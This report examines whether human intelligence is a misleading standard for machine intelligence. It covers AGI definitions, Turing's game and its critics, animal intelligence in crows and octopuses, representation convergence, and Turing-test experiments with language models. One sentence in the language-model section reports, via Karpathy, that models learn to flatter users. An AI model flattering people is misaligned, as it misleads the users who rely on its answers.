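# Is human intelligence a misleading standard for judging machine intelligence?

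## How people became the measure of machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Since the field began after the Second World War, researchers have mostly judged those machines by comparing them with people. They have used human abilities to define intelligence, to set the pass mark for machines, and to rank tasks by difficulty. In this report, "the human standard" refers to this practice.

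People became the standard for judging machine intelligence because, until recently, they were the only known working example of general intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations (how many kinds, and which, is in dispute). Anyone who wanted to build a second example had only humans to study. Some critics make the single-example argument, which holds that the human standard misleads people about machines because it rests on one known case of general intelligence.

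Most of the machines in the current dispute are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want, until it is useful for tasks such as answering questions or writing software. To compare models with each other or with people, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because every system takes the same test and researchers can repeat it cheaply.

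Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, defines AGI by comparison with people, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks include writing, programming and analysing data, but not physical tasks such as carrying furniture.

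### Definition, pass mark, ranking

A program that translates letters counts as artificial intelligence, however it works, because a person needs intelligence to translate one. This way of defining the field is as old as its name. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the name in 1955, wanted machines to behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving", as worded in Darling's *Artificial intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1968 of tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans", which Chollet quotes as a typical definition of the time.

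AI has been defined by reference to human intelligence for decades. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport, includes two such definitions from 1971 textbooks. Nils Nilsson wrote of machines that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and James Slagle of behaviour that we call intelligent when we see it in human beings. Fifty-five years later, Bengio and colleagues define AI in nearly the same words as Nilsson, by tasks that "typically require human intelligence". Glossaries have adopted this kind of definition rather than those on Rapaport's list that don't mention people. One of those, from Pei Wang in 2019, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

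OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass before they practise, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. That result compares the model with human candidates but doesn't define intelligence. The term "human-level" also compares machines with people, but across everything people can do with their minds, and someone has to choose which people to use for the comparison.

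Definitions of AGI compare machines with different groups of people. OpenAI's charter uses the paid workforce as its standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support the building of AGI. Under the agreement the two companies revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved it, according to Scientific American. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead compares machines with a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological model of human abilities to divide general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human mental tests to each. On its scale, GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, a 2025 model, was 57%.

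"Human-level" can mean anything from the ability of a median adult with a secondary education to that of Einstein. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a newly recruited, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each of ten mental faculties, the researchers would calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, sets a higher standard. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him defining AGI as a system with "the full range of cognitive abilities that humans possess", and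 proposing an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can reach the same results as Einstein.

People also use the human standard to rank tasks by difficulty. In schooling, for example, counting comes before high-school algebra, and algebra comes before a doctorate. OpenAI called GPT-5 "PhD-level". Hassabis objected, in remarks that Analytics India Magazine reported, that the chatbots of the time could still make mistakes in high-school maths and simple counting, and that a true AGI should not. The two companies disagreed about the model, but both relied on the same ranking, in which anything that can do the hardest tasks should also be able to do the easiest ones.

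People also rank tasks by difficulty outside school, less formally but probably with more influence. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that we call understanding speech or walking easy because they come naturally to us. We call playing Go (an East Asian board game) or the violin hard because not everyone can do it, and those who can needed talent and years of effort. Test designers know that the order may be different for machines. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks at every level of difficulty, partly because some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI systems, but they still define those levels by how hard people find the tasks.

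### Turing's game and his own objection to it

The best-known version of the human standard comes from the English mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing wrote that answering it by what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think" would turn the matter into an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

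In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and send back typed answers. The interrogator tries to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part, and he offered this question as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In the version that most people now know as the Turing test, the judge has to tell a human being from a machine. *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper by the AI researchers Hayes and Ford, calls that version the species test to distinguish it from the original.

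Typing the answers separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine isn't marked down for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Within those limits, the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked in another to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, although the correct total is 105721. To pass for a person, a machine has to do sums slowly and sometimes get them wrong.

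Turing himself raised the objection that the imitation game may be weighted too heavily against the machine. If a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away immediately, yet no one would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one".

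Turing replied that if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". He did not say how to judge a machine that thinks in its own way and fails. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of around a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed a Turing test, an event that, according to Scientific American, barely made the news.

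### "Not yet"

More than half a century after naming the field, McCarthy wrote *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general reader. It defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" and adds that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. Although this definition seems not to rely on a human standard, McCarthy begins his answer to the next question with "Not yet" when asked whether there is a solid definition that does not depend on relating intelligence to human intelligence.

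McCarthy's reason is that researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so they could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent. He had no wish to copy people, though, and insists in the same article that AI researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in human beings. He also calls the Turing test one-sided, because a machine that passes should certainly count as intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one. Yet he still relied on human intelligence to define the term, and he describes the field's ultimate aim as programs that solve problems and achieve goals "as well as humans".

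### The single-example argument

Hayes and Ford came close to stating the argument in 1995, when they compared machine intelligence with flight. For centuries, they write, birds were the only available examples of flight, "just as humans were the only exemplars for cognition when Turing was writing". People trying to fly built wings that flapped, and some fixed a beak to the front. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at the time, because nobody knew how birds stayed up. The beak might have been critical for stability, and copying as much as possible was one way to find out which features mattered. They say flying machines improved quickly only after their builders stopped imitating birds.

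Set out in steps, the argument about intelligence runs as follows.

1. We know one working example of general intelligence, the human mind.
2. Our ideas of what intelligence is, and of which tasks are difficult, come from that example.
3. One example cannot separate what belongs to intelligence from what belongs to the example.
4. Engineers build machines by a different process from the one that produced human minds.

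So the human standard misleads about machines.

Premise 2 covers difficulty as well as definition because the two are often linked. In a talk at the workshop behind *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed five common fallacies about progress in AI. One is assuming that whatever feels hard or easy to us is objectively hard or easy.

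An example from McCarthy illustrates premise 3. Children who can repeat long strings of digits tend to do well on other mental tests, perhaps because the exercise measures how much information a child can handle at once. Even a very limited computer can easily repeat digits, but an observer who had met only people might reasonably take a long digit span as a mark of intelligence in general. Studying people alone cannot show which of their other features are also linked to intelligence only in humans.

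Premise 4 concerns the different origins of human and machine intelligence. Evolution shaped the human brain, and each person then learns through a body and in the company of other people. A language model gets its abilities from pre-training on text and then refinement by its developers. Mitchell, in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), describes the result as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. The premise matters to the argument because a standard drawn from one kind of mind might still work well for another mind made in the same way.

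The human standard can mislead in each of its uses. A definition of intelligence based on people could exclude a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way, a worry Turing raised about his own game. Examiners who set a pass mark could credit a machine with everything the same score would imply about a person, even though the machine earned it differently. And someone who assumes that machines find the same tasks hard as people do might let a program count unchecked because it had just answered a doctoral question in chemistry. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, Eikelboom and colleagues (2021) are concerned more broadly that researchers will pursue human-like intelligence as the "golden standard" for AI when it is one of many possible forms of general intelligence.

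Others start from premise 1 and draw the opposite conclusion. Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range anyone can yet assess. He concludes that an anthropocentric frame of reference, one that takes human beings as the measure, is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

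## Whether human intelligence is the only example we have

Premise 1 of the single-example argument is that we know of only one working example of general intelligence. Whether that is true depends on what we count as general intelligence. Only humans have built telescopes and developed vaccines, but many animals can solve problems they have never met before. Until language models, only humans could discuss law, chemistry and cooking in a single conversation.

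Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, uses the strictest of these ways of counting. He takes intelligence to be the ability to solve hard problems, such as how to build spaceships. Flying doesn't qualify birds as intelligent, because evolution took "a trillion bird-years" to produce flight, while people took only hundreds of person-years. Building dams doesn't qualify beavers either, because no beaver could learn to do it without the machinery its genes put in its brain.

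Even on this count, people no longer do all the scientific work. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote, in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, that deep mathematical conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). People still built the AI and chose to use it on mathematics, so there is still one scientific civilisation, but AI now contributes to it alongside people.

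The philosopher Aaron Sloman rejected the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Mind Matters). He expected many boundaries, with no smooth scale from stones to people. *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) proposed mapping the different abilities that a system can have and the designs that produce them. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in this space the animals that exist, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. On Sloman's view, we have to say what we are counting examples of before we can say how many we have.

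### Crows and apes

The best-known case for a second example of intelligence among animals is that of corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. In *The Mentality of Crows*, Emery and Clayton (2004) reviewed experiments on corvids and compared the results with those from apes. One subject, a New Caledonian crow called Betty, had only metal wire, a material new to her, and bent it into a hook to get food out of a small bucket inside a vertical tube.

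Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Experimenters let some jays hide crickets, which the birds prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer. The jays then learned that crickets rot sooner than they had expected, and when they returned to their stores, they went to the peanuts. They had combined a memory of what they hid, where and when, with something they learned afterwards.

Emery and Clayton also tested whether jays guard against thieves. Hand-raised jays hid food either alone or while another jay watched, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had stolen from other birds moved their food to new places, but only if another jay had seen them hide it. Jays that had never stolen did not. Since no other jay was present at recovery, the birds must have remembered whether they had been watched. Emery and Clayton infer that the jays that had stolen used their own experience of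 stealing to predict what another thief would do.

Some of the ape evidence is no stronger than this. In a classic experiment, chimpanzees seemed to work out for themselves how to reach a hanging banana using sticks and boxes, but critics attributed their success to trial and error. Ravens may offer a clearer case. Some ravens faced for the first time with meat on a long string succeeded on the first trial by pulling the string up bit by bit and trapping it under a foot after each pull.

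Emery and Clayton conclude that corvids and apes share a "tool kit" of causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning ahead. Yet an ape's neocortex, the outer part of the brain that mammals use for complex thought, has neurons arranged in layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain has them in clusters. Emery and Clayton call this "divergent brain evolution with convergent mental evolution". But the comparison rests on a few striking performances, including those of a single crow, Betty, and nobody knew how much wild crows' toolmaking depended on simple reward learning. Seed, Emery and Clayton later found, in their review *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, that many explanations of how ape intelligence evolved also fit corvids, but they called for further study.

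### Inherited or evolved twice

Crows and apes are separate examples of intelligence only if their intelligence evolved separately. Their last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in bird brains resemble those in the mammalian neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later found that the bird structure and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) follows this dispute up to February 2025, when three studies in the journal *Science* reopened it with new methods.

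Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and another sends the result to the rest of the brain. To date each part of the circuit in chicks, the researchers injected embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells. In the chick circuit that most resembles the neocortex, the neurons that receive the signals form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The chick and mouse circuits also start in different regions of the embryo. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits, which work alike but develop in radically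 different ways, to the wings of birds and bats.

This reasoning assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state openly, that if two species inherited a circuit from a common ancestor, their embryos should still build it in the same way. Other biologists treat cells with matching gene activity as inherited, wherever in the embryo they began. The other two studies found some such matches. Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp down activity in other cells, with mammals and reptiles, but that many types of excitatory neuron, which pass activity on, had diverged. Hecker and colleagues, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on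 in each type of cell. They found that one group of excitatory neurons in chickens closely resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

According to Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches thinks the results vindicate Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün thinks they are closer to Karten's view. The studies compared how embryos build brain circuits, mostly in chickens and mice, and did not test the animals' intelligence. They make it likely that birds and mammals evolved much of the wiring for complex thought separately, using some parts inherited from a common ancestor.

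### Octopuses

The ancestors of octopuses split from ours about 600 million years ago, nearly twice as far back as the split between birds and mammals. In *Two Meetings and a Departure* (FSG Work in Progress), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes our last common ancestor with octopuses as something like a small, flattened worm, perhaps only millimetres long. It had nerves but not much of a brain. He calls octopuses and their relatives "an independent experiment in the evolution of large brains and complex behavior" because octopuses developed large nervous systems long after the split.

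A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range of dogs but far below the nearly 100 billion in humans. Its arms hold almost twice as many neurons as its central brain. In *The Mind of an Octopus*, Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment on how the arms and brain work together. An octopus had to send one arm through a transparent maze to reach food. At one point the arm had to leave the water, where its chemical sensors could not guide it, so the octopus had to steer it by sight. Nearly all the octopuses learned to do this, though it took them a long time.

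At the Seattle Aquarium, two keepers wore the same uniform, but one regularly fed eight giant Pacific octopuses and the other touched them with a bristly stick. Within two weeks, all eight octopuses were behaving differently towards the two keepers. Much of the animals' reputation for intelligence, however, rests on anecdotes, such as octopuses putting out aquarium lights by squirting water at the bulbs. In laboratory tests, octopuses have done fairly well but have learned slowly.

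To say how often complex brains evolved, biologists also have to decide what to count. *Why Octopuses Matter to Philosophy*, also by Godfrey-Smith, finds large nervous systems on two branches of the animal family tree, the one with vertebrates and the one with octopuses, "and nowhere else". *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* counts three branches with complex brains because it includes insects such as bees.

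None of these animals is fully independent of the others. Crows and chimpanzees inherited a backbone, a well-developed nervous system and some of the same types of neuron, and both have to find scattered food and, in many species, keep track of companions. An octopus shares far less with either of them, but it also has neurons, has to find food and avoid predators, and evolved by natural selection. A feature found in all three might be one that any intelligence needs, or just one that natural selection tends to produce in animals with large brains.

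Octopuses are more informative where they differ from us. In Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010), Godfrey-Smith hopes that they will help people work out which features of our minds are universal and which are unique to us. A rich social life doesn't seem to be one of the universal features. A well-known hypothesis holds that intelligence evolved for dealing with companions and rivals, but octopuses can tell one person from another even though they don't seem to be very social. Evidently, intelligence also doesn't require most of an animal's neurons to be in its brain. But no animal can show how a mind would turn out if natural selection had not made it.

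### Language models as a second example

In *The space of minds*, an essay from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence because they did not evolve by natural selection. He describes animal intelligence, the only kind known before, as "a single point (or a little cloud)" in a large space of minds. An older essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, draws all of humanity as a tiny dot in a similar space, while Karpathy's dot also includes crows and octopuses.

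Karpathy's main reason is that different pressures produced animals and language models. An animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave it fear, anger and a drive to reproduce, and social animals use a great deal of their brainpower to deal with friends and enemies. A language model learns to imitate human text and to guess what will earn a reward. It also learns to flatter users, because developers select the versions that users like. Karpathy also expects a model's abilities to be more uneven than an animal's, because an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, while a model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" faces nothing comparable.

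This argument from causes gives good reasons to expect language models to differ from animals, but it doesn't measure how much they differ. Very different processes can still produce similar results, just as birds and bats evolved wings separately. The main complication, which Karpathy also names, is that the first contact is "muddled" because the models learned from things people made.

The art scholar Klowden and the mathematician Tao compare the arrival of AI to the Copernican revolution in astronomy. People once put the Earth at the centre of the universe and later learned that it is one planet among many. Klowden and Tao suggest that people have likewise treated human intelligence as the centre of the cognitive universe, and are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence. They don't think people need to care less about their own planet as a result, since astronomers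 can accept that the Earth has no special place in physics and still worry about its climate.

The comparison with planets is a good reminder that a mind need not be human, or resemble ours, to belong in the same category. It is less useful for counting independent examples of intelligence. Other planets formed independently of the Earth, whereas current AI models, according to the same paper, "rely heavily on human-generated data" and on human feedback. Klowden and Tao add that a model trained on too much AI-generated material can lose its connection with reality.

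Whether language models count as a second example depends on how independent they are of human intelligence. They learn human words, and with them the way people divide the world into things worth naming. They also learn from worked solutions, arguments and mistakes that people wrote down. But they don't inherit a body, a childhood or a fear of death, and they process text very differently from a brain. Their dependence on people also varies with how they are trained. When developers reward a model for answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics, the model can find methods that no person showed it.

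Differences between people and language models are more telling than resemblances. When a model resembles us, it may have copied us from the human text it was trained on. If it plans a project in the order a person would, that doesn't show that every intelligent system must plan in that order. A difference is stronger evidence because it appeared despite that training. In an example from Klowden and Tao, a human mathematician often tries out special cases and then generalises from them, while AI models can reach a correct proof without reproducing that process. Some of these models have also made elementary errors that any trained mathematician would have unlearned early on, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. In people, the ability to prove hard theorems comes with a grasp of the basics, but those models show that a system can have the ability without that grasp.

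### Whether there are only a few ways to think

The number of independent examples would matter less if every intelligence had to end up much the same. The space of possible minds is large, and it is infinite if every mind is a piece of software, as Yampolskiy (2014) assumes in *The Universe of Minds*. But even an infinite space can contain very few good designs, and Minsky argued in 1985 that aliens would think like us because good designs are so few.

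Minsky's best evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers, each defined by a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He set out to go through them all in order, and he and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

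Minsky concluded that any mind that develops by searching through simple processes will soon come across arithmetic, and that it will be exactly our arithmetic, because no similar system works. Suppose someone tries to invent a number system without the number 4. Two plus two has to equal something else, say 5. Then 5 has to be even, so 7 and 9 must be even too, and the changes spread until every number has the properties of its old neighbour, which means the inventor has only renamed the numbers.

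He extended this reasoning from arithmetic to thought in general. He argued that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it will need ideas such as object, cause and goal, and will need to break hard problems into easier ones. He suggested that the nouns, verbs and clauses of human languages reflect these needs. He also thought that human beings probably became intelligent "in some likely way", because evolution tends to try simple designs first. If he was right, we can learn more about other minds from the single example of human intelligence than critics allow.

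Minsky himself called his arguments "very weak", and thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development. They are much stronger for counting than for grammar. He searched thousands of small machines and found one kind of arithmetic, but he made no such search for ways of dividing up a scene or planning a journey. Another essay on Read the Sequences parodies where this kind of reasoning can lead, with an argument that any intelligent alien must have two legs, with one knee each, and an upright torso, because intelligence needs hands, and so on, until the alien looks like the person making the argument. The parody shows how easily people can mistake an accident of human history for a requirement of intelligence, though it doesn't refute Minsky, who gave reasons for his claims.

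Language models have since provided a test of part of Minsky's view. He thought it hard to imagine intelligence evolving without the General Problem Solver's method, which compares the present state with the goal and looks for actions that reduce the difference. He saw no other idea of comparable power "on the horizon". Forty years later, developers got general problem-solving from networks they had first trained to predict text. Minsky's defenders can reply that the networks may have learned to set sub-goals. That is quite possible, but the human writing the networks learned from is also full of sub-goals.

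### Whether neural networks converge

A more recent version of Minsky's idea can be tested with measurements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should form a model of that world. The hypothesis predicts that networks become more alike as they grow larger and learn from more varied data.

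A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. Researchers can't compare the numbers in two networks directly, because each network uses its own coordinates, so they compare which items each network places close together. They might take 1,000 photographs with captions, feed the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. If a photograph of a beach shares four of its ten neighbours with its caption, it scores 0.4. The average score measures how well the networks agree. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, since any item has about a one in a hundred chance of being among the ten.

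*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. The usual training method tends to settle on simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The second reason resembles Minsky's claim that good ideas are scarce.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws on their work to suggest that some of the reported agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the number of possible correlations grows. It also objects on philosophical grounds that two networks could arrange their items in the same pattern without either arrangement being about the world, so researchers should also look at what a network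 can do with its representations.

Some of the agreement between vision and language models about how items relate to one another seems to survive a correction for chance, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). This agreement covers the overall arrangement as well as near neighbours, and it generally increases with the size of the models. It weakens considerably under stricter tests that compare distances. For example, two networks may both place a wolf closer to a dog than to a teapot but differ on how much closer.

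Even firm agreement between networks would not show where the agreement came from. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so networks that learn from these materials could be converging on the structure of the world or on the human record of it. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes adding human brains to the comparison, because if brains and models both approach the same picture of reality, larger and more capable models should resemble brain activity more closely. But a model that was only getting better at imitating human writing might show the same trend. A cleaner test would use networks that learn from something other than human descriptions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves toward such a test by studying networks that predict how a situation will change after an action. If these networks came to share a structure with language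 models without having learned from text, imitation would be a much less likely explanation.

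## What a single example can and cannot show

The cognitive scientist Robert French told a story about seagulls in *Subcognitive Probing* (1988) and developed it in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). It illustrates premise 3, the claim that one example cannot separate what belongs to intelligence from what belongs to the example. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls, and two philosophers are trying to define flying. One proposes moving through the air, and the other throws a pebble out to sea to show that this definition is too broad. Staying in the air for a while is also too broad, because clouds, smoke and children's balloons do that. Having wings and feathers fails too, because penguins have both and can't fly.

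The philosophers give up on defining flight and devise a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks an inventor's machine. The philosophers may run any experiment on the two but may look only at the screens, and they will certify that the machine can fly if neither of them can ever tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this Seagull Test, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and maybe only seagulls from that island.

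Strictly speaking, the philosophers have made no mistake. They wanted a sufficient condition for flight, meaning that anything that meets it is flying, and a machine that moves exactly like a flying seagull certainly is. Moving like a seagull isn't a necessary condition, because helicopters fly without doing so. The philosophers know this, and they promise inventors that failing the test will prove nothing. The test would cause trouble only if other islanders forgot the promise and began to say that helicopters can't fly.

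Like McCarthy, French believes that a machine that passed Turing's imitation game would certainly be intelligent, but that an intelligent machine could fail. The game also ignores degrees of intelligence. A sparrow is more intelligent than a spider and less intelligent than a dog, yet all three would fail. As Hayes and Ford observe, a player who is convincing in nine-tenths of what he says will still nearly always lose, so researchers can't use the game to measure partial progress. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French compares the game to a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. The committee will never certify a weak person, but only because nobody can lift the rock.

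### Whether a machine has to live as we live

French also made the bolder claim that no machine could pass a strict Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do. Over a lifetime, people build up a vast network of associations between ideas, mostly without noticing. He calls a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals part of this network. For example, a judge could ask how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a child's teddy bear, and how good it would be for a glamorous film star. The word isn't in the dictionary, but it suggests "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling to English speakers, and most of them would give it to the bear. A judge could also ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places, which is easy for anyone who crawled under a pile of them as a child.

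In the strict test that French described in 2000, the interrogator first puts a long list of such questions to a large random sample of people from the same population as the human player. During the game she asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the sample's. French was sure that, with enough questions, she would always identify a computer that had not lived a human life. She would also reject plenty of intelligent people, including many from other cultures. He imagines someone born with eyes on his knees, whose answers about bicycles and long trousers would show that he was different.

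In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney tried some of the questions on a machine that had no experience of anything. He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often certain words appeared near each other. For the teddy bear, 508,833 pages contained both "teddy" and "bear", and 421 of them had a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". The corresponding counts were 4 of 21,682 pages for an accountant in a film and 1 of 12,216 for a glamorous actress.

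Turney had decided in advance how to convert these rates into scores from 1 to 10, and allowed himself only one try at each question. "Flugly" scored 10 for the bear, 2 for the accountant and 1 for the actress. French had also thought the name right for a bear and awful for an actress, though he thought it suited the accountant better than a score of 2 implies. As musical instruments, coconut shells scored 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. French had suggested 3 or even 4 for a radio.

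This evidence is thin because Turney checked the answers against only an informal survey, and some of the page counts are tiny. The only page found for the actress was about an advertising campaign for milk and contained the word "Fluid". A wet bath towel scored 5 for its smell because the search found only three relevant pages, none of which called it nice or bad. But French had claimed that a machine without human experience could not do this at all, so even a crude partial success is evidence against his claim.

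Turney agrees with French that the Turing test is too strong and that a truly alien mind would fail it. He disagrees only about whether a machine needs a body to pass. On that point, French seems to have made the mistake his own story warns against. His only example was humans, who get their associations from living, so he assumed that living was the only way to get them. A machine can get many of these associations from what people have written about their lives.

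Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, moved from sample questions to whole conversations. In their experiments, first reported in 2025, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the person. The players, 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from a recruitment website, played about a thousand games. In some games the language model was given only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others it was also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games.

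A system's pass rate is the share of games in which the interrogator mistook it for the person, so random guessing would produce a rate of about 50%.

| System | Instructions | Length of game | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
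| GPT-4o | without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| ELIZA | none | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-5 | with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | none | 15 minutes | 17% |

Hayes and Ford complained that Turing's game is an experiment designed to detect nothing. If an interrogator finds no difference between the players, there may be none, or the interrogator may have asked poor questions. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple hand-written rules. Interrogators who were merely guessing would have taken ELIZA for the person half the time, but the actual interrogators did so in fewer than a quarter of games.

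None of these models had a body or a childhood, so French was wrong about the Turing test as people usually run it. He could still be right about the strict version, in which the interrogator has already tried her questions on a large sample of people. No interrogator did that here. Most made small talk, and asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models could easily imitate answers about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because people have written so much about them. GPT-4.5's pass rate of 73% also sets it apart from people, so an interrogator who compared answers statistically might identify a machine because it was too convincing.

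Interrogators with special knowledge may do better. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, recall an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Their own test, in Finnish, did not show this advantage. They expected OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person in 23 exchanges, and were right in only 2.

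These experiments count against French's claim that a machine has to live as we live, but they strongly support his view that the Turing test examines human intelligence and not intelligence in general. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its pass rate without changing the model. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs, but it scored about the same as ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that can do neither. If failing the test were a sign of low intelligence, GPT-4o would be no more intelligent than ELIZA.

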